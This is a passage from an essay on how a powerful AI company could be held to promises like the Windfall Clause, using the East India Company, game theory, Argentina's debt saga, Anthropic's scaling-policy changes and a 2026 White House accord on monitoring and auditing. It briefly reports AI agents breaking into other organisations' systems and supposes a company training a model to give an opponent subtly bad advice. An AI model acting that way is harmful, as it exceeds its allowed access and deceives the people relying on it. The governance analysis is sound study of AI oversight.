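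In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to put the Company's Indian government under commissioners whom Parliament would name. The Company campaigned hard against it, and the House of Lords rejected it after King George III let it be known that he would treat anyone who voted for it as his enemy. William Pitt the Younger, who became prime minister as a result, passed a milder Act in 1784, which created a Board of Control. The Board, made up of ministers and other royal advisers, could overrule the directors on war, peace and government in India. The directors kept the right to appoint most officials, which was worth a great deal to their families and friends. Under the 1793 Act the Company paid for the Board, up to £5,000 a year for members' salaries and £11,000 for staff and other costs. Funding its own regulator could have helped the Company capture it, but the king, not the Company,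 appointed the Board's members and could dismiss them.

The House of Commons impeached Hastings in 1787, sending him for trial in the House of Lords. Edmund Burke led the prosecution, which accused him of corruption and of breaking faith with Indian rulers. The trial opened in February 1788, and the Lords acquitted him of every charge in April 1795. His defence cost him about £70,000. The Company then granted him a pension of £4,000 a year and lent him £50,000 without interest. Some historians think the trial made later governors more careful. But Parliament had tried one man for conduct that the Company had often rewarded, and the people he was accused of wronging got no compensation.

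Mukunda writes that almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons in the 1770s owned the Company's shares or received money from it. Parliament still limited dividends in 1767 and later imposed the Regulating Act. Shareholders didn't always agree with the directors, and an MP with a few hundred pounds of stock might have cared more about his taxes or his party. But those MPs rarely had any reason to ask whether Bengal was paying too much.

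The Company's rule ended because its own soldiers mutinied. The mutiny began among Indian troops in the Bengal army in May 1857, and the rebellion spread across northern India. Britain took more than a year to defeat it. The Company's defenders in London relied on a petition to Parliament drafted by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of the Company's senior officials. But an Act of August 2, 1858 transferred the Company's territories, army and debts to the Crown, effective November 1.

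Ilbert concluded that whenever a chartered company begins to rule a large territory, the government soon has to take responsibility for the company's finances and control its actions. The East India Company received its first government loan eight years after it began to do so, came under the Board of Control after 19 years, and stopped governing after 93.

### What carries over to an AI company

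The Windfall Clause could easily fail as the 1793 duty did, because it also takes its share only after expenses. Even in good faith, an AI company could spend so much of its revenue on computing that little was left to share, much as Wellesley spent India's on wars. A duty based on revenue would avoid this, but it could ruin a company that was losing money, as the £400,000 payment helped to do in 1772.

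Courts seem less likely to give an AI company the protection they gave the East India Company as a ruler. That protection rested on the Crown and Parliament having authorised a private company to make treaties and wage war, and no AI company has a comparable authorisation. A court would almost certainly treat a promise to donate profits as an ordinary contract. An AI company is more likely to be protected when it works for a government. Davis shows that American judges cited the Nawab's case for more than a century, and that it contributed to the rule that courts should not decide political questions. Since 1988 American law has also shielded military contractors from some lawsuits over equipment built to the government's specifications. An AI company that chose targets or ran border controls for a state might persuade a judge that its conduct there was the state's, and people it had harmed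 could then lose in court, as the Rajah's widow did. If governments replaced a windfall contract with a treaty, the beneficiaries might also lose the right to sue.

A government trying to control an AI company as powerful as a state would lack much of what eventually let Parliament control the Company. The Company needed a loan in 1773, and until 1833 it needed Parliament to renew its trading privileges every few decades. Ministers used those occasions to demand changes. A company with $2.37 trillion in yearly profits would not need a loan, and modern company charters usually last forever. Standard Oil also had plenty of money and gave governments no such opening, so they had to win in court.

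Geography also helped Parliament. The Company's army was in India, but its directors, warehouses, shareholders and best customers were in London, so Parliament could restrain it by a vote even when it could defy Indian rulers. Most of its soldiers were Indians with loyalties of their own, and many mutinied in 1857. An AI company whose power came from software could hold that power in the same country as the government trying to restrain it. If it ever had AI-operated weapons, it would be less likely to face a mutiny.

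Some differences favour today's governments. Letters no longer take six months, a regulator can examine a company's records from another continent, and reporters would notice a famine within days. No AI company rules a population with nowhere else to complain. But if a company keeps its best systems for internal use, even a nearby regulator could find it almost as hard to observe as London found Bengal.

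The British state eventually gained control of the Company and used that control mainly for Britain's benefit. Under the Crown, India's taxpayers kept paying the shareholders' dividend until 1874, and they also paid much of the cost of suppressing the rebellion. The US government could likewise use an AI company's windfall mainly for Americans.

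## Why a party with no court above it keeps its promises

When the East India Company stopped paying the Mughal emperor, he had no court to appeal to. If an AI company became as powerful as a state, its creditors would be in the same position. States regularly make promises to lenders, allies and their own citizens that no court can enforce, and they keep many of them.

### Hobbes and the sword

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". If two people agree to swap goods and one delivers first, the other can keep everything. Both know this, so neither wants to go first. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign, a ruler or assembly strong enough to punish anyone who breaks a promise.

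Nobody can punish the sovereign, and Hobbes accepted this. In his account, the subjects make their agreement with one another, not with the sovereign, so the sovereign cannot break it. If a subject alleged a breach anyway, no judge could settle the question, and the two sides would be back to fighting. The sovereign can't bind itself by passing a law either, because it can repeal any law it finds inconvenient.

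Hobbes also answered a character he called the Foole, who thinks it sensible to break a promise whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes replied that people who cheat their allies keep them only as long as nobody notices, and that it is foolish to stake one's life on other people's mistakes. He applied this argument only where the other side had already performed or some power could compel performance. But part of it works without a judge, since anyone who needs other people's cooperation has something to lose by cheating them.

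### When keeping a promise pays

Game theorists model this with repeated games, in which the same parties deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a company has promised to pay *c* every year. Being trusted is worth *v* a year to it, perhaps through cheaper borrowing or easier hiring. A dollar next year is worth *d* dollars to it today, where *d* is less than one. If it stops paying, it loses the value of trust from the following year onwards, and with probability *p* it also suffers a single sanction that costs it *F*.

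A company that stops paying saves *c* this year and every later year. Because later savings count for less, they add up to *c*/(1 − *d*) in today's money. The lost trust adds up in the same way but starts a year later, so it is worth *dv*/(1 − *d*). The sanction costs *pF* on average. The company keeps paying if stopping would save it no more than it would lose:

$$\frac{c}{1-d} \le \frac{dv}{1-d} + pF$$

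Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives the most that the company will pay each year:

$$c \le dv + (1-d)\,pF$$

The numbers in the table are illustrative. The company owes 80 a year, *d* is 0.9, and the sanction would cost 500.

| Yearly value of being trusted | Chance of the sanction | Most the company will pay a year | Promise to pay 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 54 + 40 = 94 | kept |
| 20 | 80% | 18 + 40 = 58 | broken |
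| 60 | 10% | 54 + 5 = 59 | broken |
| 20 | 10% | 18 + 5 = 23 | broken |

In this example, losing either the trust or the threat is enough to break the promise.

A single sanction has little effect because the company weighs it against payments that never end. If a court could impose the same fine every year, the last term would be *pF* instead of (1 − *d*)*pF*, and the limit in the top row would rise from 94 to 454. Much of a court's strength comes from its ability to impose sanctions repeatedly.

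Without any court, the company in the earlier example would keep paying $247 billion a year only if being trusted were worth at least $274 billion a year to it. It would have to expect to lose more than a tenth of its profits because customers, staff or lenders objected to its treatment of a charity, which seems unlikely. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that states have several reputations, so a government that breaks an environmental treaty may lose little credibility as a military ally. Similarly, businesses that buy AI to write software might not care whether the AI's maker had paid the distributor.

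People also have to notice the breach. If outsiders had only a 50% chance of finding out, the 54 in the top row would fall to 27 and the company would break its promise. The condition also assumes that trust is worth the same every year. A company that expected to dominate its market soon could expect to need other people's trust less, which would lower the right-hand side well before it was dominant.

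### English public debt after 1688

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast, makes the best-known historical case that a state can bind itself. The Stuart kings of England forced subjects to make loans, dismissed judges who ruled against them and, in January 1672, stopped repaying about £1.3 million that goldsmith-bankers had advanced. Charles II needed the money for a war with the Dutch that began a few months later, and a king in that position cares little about future borrowing.

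In 1688 Parliament's allies replaced James II with William and Mary. After that, the Crown could raise taxes only through Parliament, which met every year, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament had removed two kings in forty years, which gave later monarchs reason to respect these limits. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, while the interest on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that lenders had come to believe the government would pay.

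Critics doubt that the constitution deserves so much of the credit. Gregory Clark (1996) studied returns on land and other private property from 1540 to 1800 and found no sign that investors felt safer after 1688. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades afterward and moved with wars. David Stasavage (2003) found that the government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs were in power, and many of its creditors were Whigs. If he is right, lenders trusted the government because defaulting would have hurt its own supporters. A windfall's beneficiaries would have no such influence over the company that owed them.

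The goldsmiths' case supports the critics. The House of Lords, acting as the highest court, ruled in their favour in 1700. Parliament then granted them 3% interest and reserved the right to cancel the debt by paying half of it. The court had no way to make Parliament pay the rest.

### How law binds a government

Jack Goldsmith and Daryl Levinson argue in *Law for States* (2009) that constitutional law has the same weakness that has long made lawyers doubt international law is really law. No world police force enforces international law, and the government that a constitution is meant to bind commands the police. If constitutions restrain governments anyway, something other than force must explain it, and the same explanation might work between countries.

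In June 1952, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills, as he had done to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Truman thought the ruling was wrong but gave the mills back at once. The judges had no soldiers to enforce the ruling, but everyone learned from it at the same time that he would be breaking the law if he kept the mills. He needed the cooperation of Congress, officials and voters to govern. Politicians also expect to be in opposition one day and want the rules to hold when they are.

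Levinson and Goldsmith don't claim that these pressures always work. The pressures depend on power being divided among many people who can refuse to help. An AI company has lenders, suppliers and staff who could also react to a ruling, but it has no opposition party waiting to take over.

### Promises the powerful can't sell

A powerful party can also lose good deals because no court can hold it to its promises. Suppose a company gains $10 billion a year from a risky use of its AI that costs the public $30 billion. The public could pay it $20 billion to stop, and both would be better off. The economist Daron Acemoglu explains in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why such bargains fail when one side controls enforcement. If the company keeps its power, it can take the money and carry on. If it gives up its power first, the public no longer has any reason to pay.

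The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the "right" to be sued is valuable because it lets a company make promises that others will accept. An AI company beyond the reach of courts would lose that right. With only its promise to rely on, governments might refuse to license it, or customers might refuse to give it sensitive data. This gives a company some reason to preserve a court's power over it, but only while it wants something that others can withhold.

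Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that nineteenth-century elites in Western Europe gave more people the vote for a related reason. Promises of future redistribution would not have prevented a revolution, because the elites could have broken them once the threat had passed, while giving people the vote was harder to reverse.

### How the terms decay

Even a promise that both sides intend to keep can stop suiting the stronger one. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies, called this the obsolescing bargain. A poor country that wants a mine offers generous terms, because the company could invest elsewhere and may find nothing. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it, and the government has learned how profitable it is. The government then repeatedly asks for more.

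Saudi Arabia made such a bargain in 1933, when it gave Standard Oil of California a sixty-year concession in return for a loan and a modest royalty on each ton of oil. In 1950 the two sides agreed to split the profits equally. The government bought 25% of the operating company, Aramco, in 1973, raised its share to 60% the next year and owned all of it by 1980, more than a decade before the concession was due to end.

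With AI, the government's position could be the one that weakens. It is strongest now, while companies need electricity, permits and chips. If the government came to depend on one company's models, that company could ask to renegotiate, much as OpenAI exchanged its capped-profit promise for a share allocation as its value grew. Vernon's original version also applies in part, because a data centre, like a mine, is hard to move. But Stephen Kobrin (1987) found little sign of obsolescing bargains in manufacturing, where companies kept bringing in technology that the host country couldn't get otherwise. AI developers look more like those manufacturers than like the oil companies, as long as they keep improving their models.

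### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. The company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to the wording quoted by PC Gamer. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

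Nobody outside Anthropic could sue to enforce the pledge, and it contained an exception. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how the exception grew. The first version let Anthropic loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if a rival was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

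On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic (2026) wrote that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards. It cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". It also admitted that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund add that a company has a reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold if doing so triggers an expensive pause.

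The repeated-game condition explains the argument about competitors. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a company would lose 80 by pausing if its rivals carry on and 30 if they pause too. With no sanction and trust worth 60, the company will accept a loss of at most 54, so it will pause with the others but not alone. Anthropic now divides its safeguards in a similar way. It will maintain its existing protections whatever others do, and it lists the more demanding ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It also has public goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

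The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they would rather a company admitted this than left in place a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also think the old pledge made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more embarrassing, and so less likely.

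Some people lost trust in Anthropic, but there is little sign that this hurt its business. Nine months later investors bought its shares eagerly, although its value has since fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion. This is weak evidence that the change did no commercial harm, because Anthropic's fast growth could easily hide a loss of goodwill.

Anthropic then paused some of its work without having promised to. After AI agents from several developers broke into other organisations' systems, more than 1,100 employees of the leading companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited the letter with prompting the training pauses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced that summer. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early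 training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for AI research.

So reputation can affect what a company does even after it withdraws a promise. The hacks had made safety matter more to Anthropic's reputation, and pausing hurt the company less while OpenAI was also holding back. But Anthropic chose when to begin each pause and how long it would last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that set out the November measures, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

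In April, Anthropic (2026) revised its policy to clarify that it may pause development whenever it thinks fit, which any company could already do. A more useful change that month let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and help choose its board. They can't make the company pause, but outside reviews make it harder for Anthropic to hide a reason for pausing.

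### The White House accord

If companies will accept limits only together, they need a way to agree on them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026, is a modest attempt. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the rest. The signatories suggest only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

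The accord doesn't cover pauses or money. It also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company can choose an examiner it likes. When a promise rests on reputation, an auditor matters mainly because it makes outsiders more likely to notice a breach, and a friendly auditor helps less with that.

The signatories had no deadlines until December 3, when they met Trump's AI task force. By December 31, each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes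 that the accord has no clear penalty for missing a deadline and no deadline for finishing an audit.

OpenAI has already started bringing in outside assessors. On November 16 it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

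thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this plausibly meets the accord but falls short of what Altman had pledged on September 12, which was evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI's announcement cites the accord and leaves out that pledge. A company with several overlapping promises can keep the easiest one and point to it.

Earlier experience with voluntary commitments is mixed. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the safety commitments they had made to the Biden White House in 2023. The average score was 52%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft. The scores count only what companies had disclosed, so some of those zeros may reflect secrecy.

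The accord has some legal force. A company that claimed to have an independent auditor when it had none could face a consumer-protection suit like the one California has brought against OpenAI. But that law punishes false statements, so a company could avoid liability by openly withdrawing from the accord, as Anthropic did with its pledge.

The law can also discourage companies from agreeing on shared limits. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow the technology down. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now want common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, sets them out. A statute could impose those rules on every developer without an agreement among the companies,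 and it would give someone the power to punish a breach.

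## Ways to place enforcement beyond the company's reach

A law or contract helps only if someone can still enforce it once the company is powerful. Several proposals try to arrange this while the company is still weak enough to accept the terms.

### Courts, borrowed AI and an ownership stake

*The Windfall Clause* lists five safeguards against a company that uses its wealth and technology to escape its debt. One is to make the company pay the distributor's lawyers. The others concern the choice of court, access to the company's AI, and an ownership stake for the distributor.

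The report recommends choosing courts whose orders reach widely, in places where officials reliably enforce them. This mainly protects against the company relocating, because a court in New York or London can often give orders to the banks that handle a company's money, wherever its headquarters are. A contract can name several courts, so the distributor has an alternative if one country's judges come under pressure. But the company could ask a friendly court for an anti-suit injunction, which would forbid the distributor from suing elsewhere. Legislators can also change the law a court applies, and the courts with the widest reach are in the United States, where the company would probably have the most influence.

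Access to AI addresses outspending. In the Tullock model, suppose the company's AI makes each dollar it spends on a lawsuit count as much as *a* dollars of the claimant's. Spending still follows the stakes, and the claimant's chance of winning becomes

$$\frac{V_2}{aV_1+V_2}$$

If the stakes are equal and *a* is 10, the claimant's chance falls from 50% to 9%, and giving both sides the same AI restores it to 50%. But the company would have to promise this access too, and keep that promise while the two sides are already fighting. It could hand over a weaker version, train it to give subtly bad advice, or read the distributor's questions. An independent firm could hold a copy of the model and run it for the distributor, though few companies would let their most valuable asset out of their control. The distributor could also rent AI from a competitor. That would work well today, when the leading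 companies are a few months apart, but not against a company whose rivals had fallen far behind.

If the distributor owns shares, the company can't pay dividends to its ordinary shareholders and leave the distributor out. Directors also owe it the same duties they owe other shareholders. The report would give these shares no votes, and would let the company issue new preferred shares with a superior claim to windfall profits so that it could still attract investors. A hostile company could use the same power to make the distributor's stake nearly worthless. If the distributor owned 10 of 100 shares and the company sold 300 new ones to friendly investors at a fraction of their value, the stake would shrink to 2.5%. The contract can forbid this, but then the distributor would again have to sue to enforce a contract. A company can also keep its profits for decades instead of paying dividends.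 Alphabet, Google's parent, paid its first dividend in 2024, twenty years after Google went public.

### Selling the right to be paid

Cullen O'Keefe (2022) published Leike's critique of the Clause in the post *Jan Leike*. He said he was "not very sold" on the critique, partly because the contract can name a single recipient instead of leaving scattered beneficiaries to sue. He called turning the claim into a security, which investors can trade like a bond, the "gold standard", but did not explain why in detail.

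Investors who had paid for part of the claim would probably have the money and the motive to pursue it. If the claim's price fell while the company's profits rose, that would warn others that investors expected the company to refuse to pay. Refusing to pay investors would alarm people who also buy the company's ordinary bonds, whereas lenders might not care how a company treats a charity. If pension funds held part of the claim, they would lobby against any law that cancelled it.

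Bonds also give their holders a way to act together. A trustee, usually a bank, represents all the holders of an American corporate bond, and after a default, holders of 25% can usually demand that the company repay the whole debt. The trustee deducts its costs from what it recovers before paying the holders, so it can spend on a lawsuit roughly as a single owner of the whole claim would, even if thousands of people hold small pieces.

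In 2005, Argentina gave its creditors warrants, much like windfall securities, that paid extra in years when the economy grew faster than a set rate. The government later changed the base year it used to calculate growth, and the figure for 2013 came out just below the threshold. Investors sued in London, and in 2023 the High Court ruled that Argentina had used the wrong figures and owed the holders about €1.3 billion. Argentina lost its appeals, but the investors had collected only part of the money by 2025. This precedent suggests that investors could win a similar dispute over how to measure world output but then struggle to collect.

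The biggest drawback is that whoever buys the security gets the windfall. In the 2020 report's example, the company might one day owe $488 billion a year, but the expected cost at signing was $649 million. A distributor that sold the whole claim at signing might get about that much for humanity, and investors would get the rest. The distributor could instead sell a tenth of the claim, with a term that forbids the company from paying investors unless it pays the distributor in the same proportion.

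A company could undo this by frightening investors into selling their securities, buying them cheaply and then voting to weaken the terms. Bond contracts usually prevent that by excluding votes from bonds the issuer owns. Repeal by Congress would be harder to prevent, though it would now face organised opposition.

### How hedge funds made Argentina pay

Governments are harder to collect debts from than any company today. No bankruptcy court covers them, and sovereign immunity stops foreign courts from seizing most of their property. Since 1976 American law has let creditors sue a foreign state over its commercial dealings, but a creditor who wins can generally seize only property the state uses for business.

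Argentina stopped paying its foreign bondholders at the end of 2001. It had issued many of the bonds under New York law and accepted the jurisdiction of New York's courts. In 2005 it offered to swap the old bonds for new ones at a loss to creditors. *Settling Sovereign Debt's "Trial of the Century"* (Cruces and Samples, 2016) puts that loss at about 73%, compared with an average of 37% in other countries' restructurings. Argentina's Congress pressed creditors to accept by passing a "Padlock Law" that barred the government from reopening the offer. The government suspended the law to make a second offer in 2010, which brought the share of debt exchanged to about 93% and left bonds worth about $6 billion outstanding. The old bonds had no collective action clause, which lets a large majority of holders accept a deal for everyone.

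NML Capital, owned by the hedge fund Elliott Management, bought defaulted Argentine bonds at a steep discount. It sued in New York and won, but couldn't collect. *Argentina vs Holdouts. The Complete Saga (2005-2016)* (Bustillo and Marinozzi, 2022) describes how creditors failed to seize the central bank's reserves or assets bound for the state pension system. Most of Argentina's property was at home, where the courts refused to honour the American judgments. In October 2012 NML persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release two months later.

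NML succeeded by using a short *pari passu* (Latin for "on equal footing") clause in the old bonds, in which Argentina promised to rank them equally with its other foreign debt. NML argued that Argentina broke this promise whenever it paid the new bondholders but not the holdouts. In February 2012 Judge Thomas Griesa agreed and forbade further payments on the new bonds unless Argentina also paid the holdouts, according to Jones Day's *Sovereign Debt Update*. FindLaw's *2nd Circuit* reports that an appeals court upheld his ruling in October, in a case over $1.33 billion of defaulted bonds.

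Griesa's order also restricted the financial firms that passed Argentina's payments on to investors, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Pari Passu Undone* points out. In June 2014 Argentina sent $539 million to the Bank of New York Mellon for the new bondholders, but the order kept the bank from passing it on. Argentina defaulted again at the end of July, although it had the money and wanted to pay.

President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner still did not settle. Her government passed a law to move the payments to Buenos Aires, and Griesa held the country in contempt. Voters then elected Mauricio Macri, who wanted Argentina to be able to borrow abroad again. Courthouse News reported that a settlement came within two months. On February 29, 2016, Argentina agreed to pay NML and other large holdouts $4.6 billion, about three-quarters of what they claimed, according to Jones Day's *Sovereign Debt Update*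 (2016). Griesa required Argentina to repeal the Padlock Law and the payment law before he would lift his order, according to Justia's *NML Capital, Ltd. v. The Republic of Argentina*. Argentina paid that April, more than fourteen years after the default, according to The Express Tribune's *Argentina pays 'vulture funds' to end debt saga* (2016).

NML's success depended on several conditions. NML had to be rich enough to sue for over a decade, and the possible profit had to justify the wait. Cruces and Samples calculate that investors in the seven bonds with the most holdouts would have multiplied their money about eight times if they had won judgments in 2008. A charity without other income couldn't have held out so long. The payments also had to pass through firms that obeyed Griesa, and Argentina had to want to use New York to pay other creditors and borrow more. Even then, the change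 of government was probably decisive.

An AI company has no sovereign immunity, so a creditor could seize its bank accounts and buildings more easily than a state's. A windfall contract could also copy NML's successful tactic by forbidding the company to pay dividends, buy back shares or pay interest on its bonds while it owed the distributor money. A court could then order banks not to process those payments. The contract should state this plainly, because Griesa's reading of *pari passu* surprised most sovereign debt lawyers, and later in 2016 his court said it would grant such injunctions only in extraordinary circumstances (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2016). But a company that paid no dividends and had no need to borrow would have little to fear from blocked payments.

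### Guarantees and collateral in several countries

Argentina was hard to collect from mainly because its own courts had jurisdiction over its property. A windfall contract could avoid this by attaching the debt to property in several countries while the company was still willing to agree. Each local subsidiary that owned a data centre would guarantee the whole debt and give the distributor a mortgage on the building and its equipment. If the company stopped paying, a court in each country would only have to enforce an ordinary mortgage against a local company. The distributor could also use arbitration. About 170 countries have agreed in a 1958 treaty to enforce foreign arbitration awards, which are generally easier to enforce abroad than court judgments.

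Collateral would have to be very large to make a company pay a windfall debt. Suppose the distributor had mortgages on $300 billion of data centres and was certain to seize them after a default, which it could do only once. In the earlier repeated-game calculation, where a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, that threat alone would secure payments of only $30 billion a year, about an eighth of the $247 billion in the running example. Losing working data centres would cost the company more than their resale price, but possibly not eight times as much. The company could also ship the chips elsewhere before it defaulted, and a company that rented its computing would have little to mortgage.

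The recipients can be in several countries too. The 2020 report suggests setting up several windfall trusts, with a way to cut off and replace any that becomes corrupt. For its alternative, a grant-making fund, it recommends managers who live in different countries, ideally countries that respect contracts, can defend themselves and are unlikely to act together. A company or government would then have to win over several countries at once. However, the US government can press other countries hard on behalf of American technology companies, as it did to get Canada to drop its digital tax.

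Nobody has yet checked the Windfall Clause thoroughly country by country. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* is part of a series meant to test it in seven common-law jurisdictions, but the writer shelved the project in 2023 because of other work.

### Handing over shares before the windfall

A company could give shares to an independent trust now, so that no one has to collect from it later. To get the shares back, it would have to persuade a court or a legislature to help, whereas it could keep cash it owed by not paying. Unlike the holder of a windfall debt, a shareholder also keeps its claim if the company spins off a valuable unit or is broken up, as Rockefeller did when Standard Oil was split.

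For a company whose profits are *p* percent of gross world product, with *p* between 1 and 10, the 2020 report's schedule takes this fraction of profits:

$$\frac{0.009+0.2\,(p-1)}{p}$$

That is 0.9% at *p* = 1, about 10% at *p* = 2 and 18% at *p* = 10. So a trust would need about 10% of the shares to match the Clause's claim in the running example. At Anthropic's recent value of about $1.3 trillion, giving the trust that stake would cost the other shareholders about $130 billion today, far more than signing the Clause would. This is the main reason to doubt that companies would agree to an early transfer.

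The company could give shares to a trust more cheaply by using an escrow agent. It would issue the shares now and give them to the agent, who would pass them to the trust if the company's market value stayed above, say, $20 trillion for a year. If that hadn't happened by a set date, the agent would return the shares to the company. The agent could check the market value on a stock exchange without relying on the company's accounts. If the company were very unlikely to reach the target, the arrangement would cost shareholders little. The company could try to prevent the transfer by taking itself off the exchange, so the agreement would have to treat that as reaching the target.

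Some companies have given foundations lasting ownership. The Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his brewery, and the foundation still controls the Carlsberg group. Google promised roughly 1% of its equity and profits to charity when it went public in 2004 and, according to the 2020 report, followed through the next year. These gifts were binding because the money or shares had changed hands. Anthropic's new fund won't offer the same protection if Anthropic continues to own it.

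Whoever supervises the trustees can still divert a trust from its purpose. The Hershey trust, which controls the chocolate company and exists to support a school for poor children, decided to sell its stake in 2002. The town feared losing jobs, and Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, got a court to stop the sale. The trustees then abandoned it. A state that hosted a global windfall trust could use the same power to keep the money or the company in the state.

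Recipients may also have their own reasons to refuse money. In 1946 a Belgian mining company, embarrassed by its wartime uranium profits, offered the colonial government of the Congo a large cheque for social welfare. According to the 2020 report, the governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

### Public ownership

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to make the American public half-owner of the largest AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time 50% tax in their own shares, which would go into a national fund. According to Broadband Breakfast, the tax would apply to companies with AI activities and at least $200 million in yearly receipts, and would cover only the AI part of companies with other businesses. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list provided by Congress, would vote the shares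 and could block decisions they thought harmful.

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could start by paying out 5% of its value a year, or more than $1,000 for each American. Most AI developers pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its 50% stake in each company would fall below 25% after 14 years, and its power to block decisions would shrink.

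Others want a public stake for different reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump had proposed a direct stake in AI companies but had not said how large. His commerce secretary favoured a sovereign wealth fund, and his treasury secretary wanted to use the shares for Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children. Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. Sanders's bill had no official cosponsors in June. After the November elections, The Business Times' opinion piece *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* noted that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed supported a 50% stake and that Trump had threatened to veto any AI bill he disagreed with.

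A government that already owns half the shares doesn't need to sue for part of the profits. Taking shares as a tax also avoids an obstacle the 2020 report identified. If a fund tried to buy a large stake, directors could use a "poison pill", which makes the purchase prohibitively expensive by letting the other shareholders buy new shares at a discount. The companies would probably still argue in court that the tax is a seizure of property without compensation.

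The more serious problem is that the government would profit from companies it has to regulate. American states faced a similar problem after the tobacco settlement. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. The company warned that the bond might bankrupt it and stop its payments to the states. Attorneys general from more than thirty states, whose offices had sued the industry a few years before, asked the judge to reduce the bond, and the judge did.

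The earlier model of threats gives a rough idea of how much ownership could weaken a regulator. Suppose a government with no shares in the company lost 10 cents for every dollar of punishment it imposed. If it owned half the company, it would lose 60 cents. Without shares, its threat to impose a $100 billion loss had an expected cost to the company of $80 billion. With half the shares, the company would know that the government would never carry out the threat. The government could use its votes instead of threats, but half the votes would only let it block decisions, not force them. Citizens who receive a yearly payment may also object if the commissioners vote for a safety measure that reduces it.

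Norway reduced this conflict by separating the roles. One public body regulates oil, the state owns a majority of the oil company Equinor, and the oil fund invests only abroad, so its value doesn't depend on the Norwegian companies that ministers regulate. The Sanders fund would hold shares in exactly the companies that Washington needs to regulate. It would also pay only Americans, so it would do little for the people in other countries whom the Windfall Clause is meant to benefit.

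### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Employees who refuse to break the law limit what a company can do, and that limit weakens as AI takes over their jobs. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, to obey human laws. O'Keefe has said that Leike's critique of the Windfall Clause partly inspired the idea.

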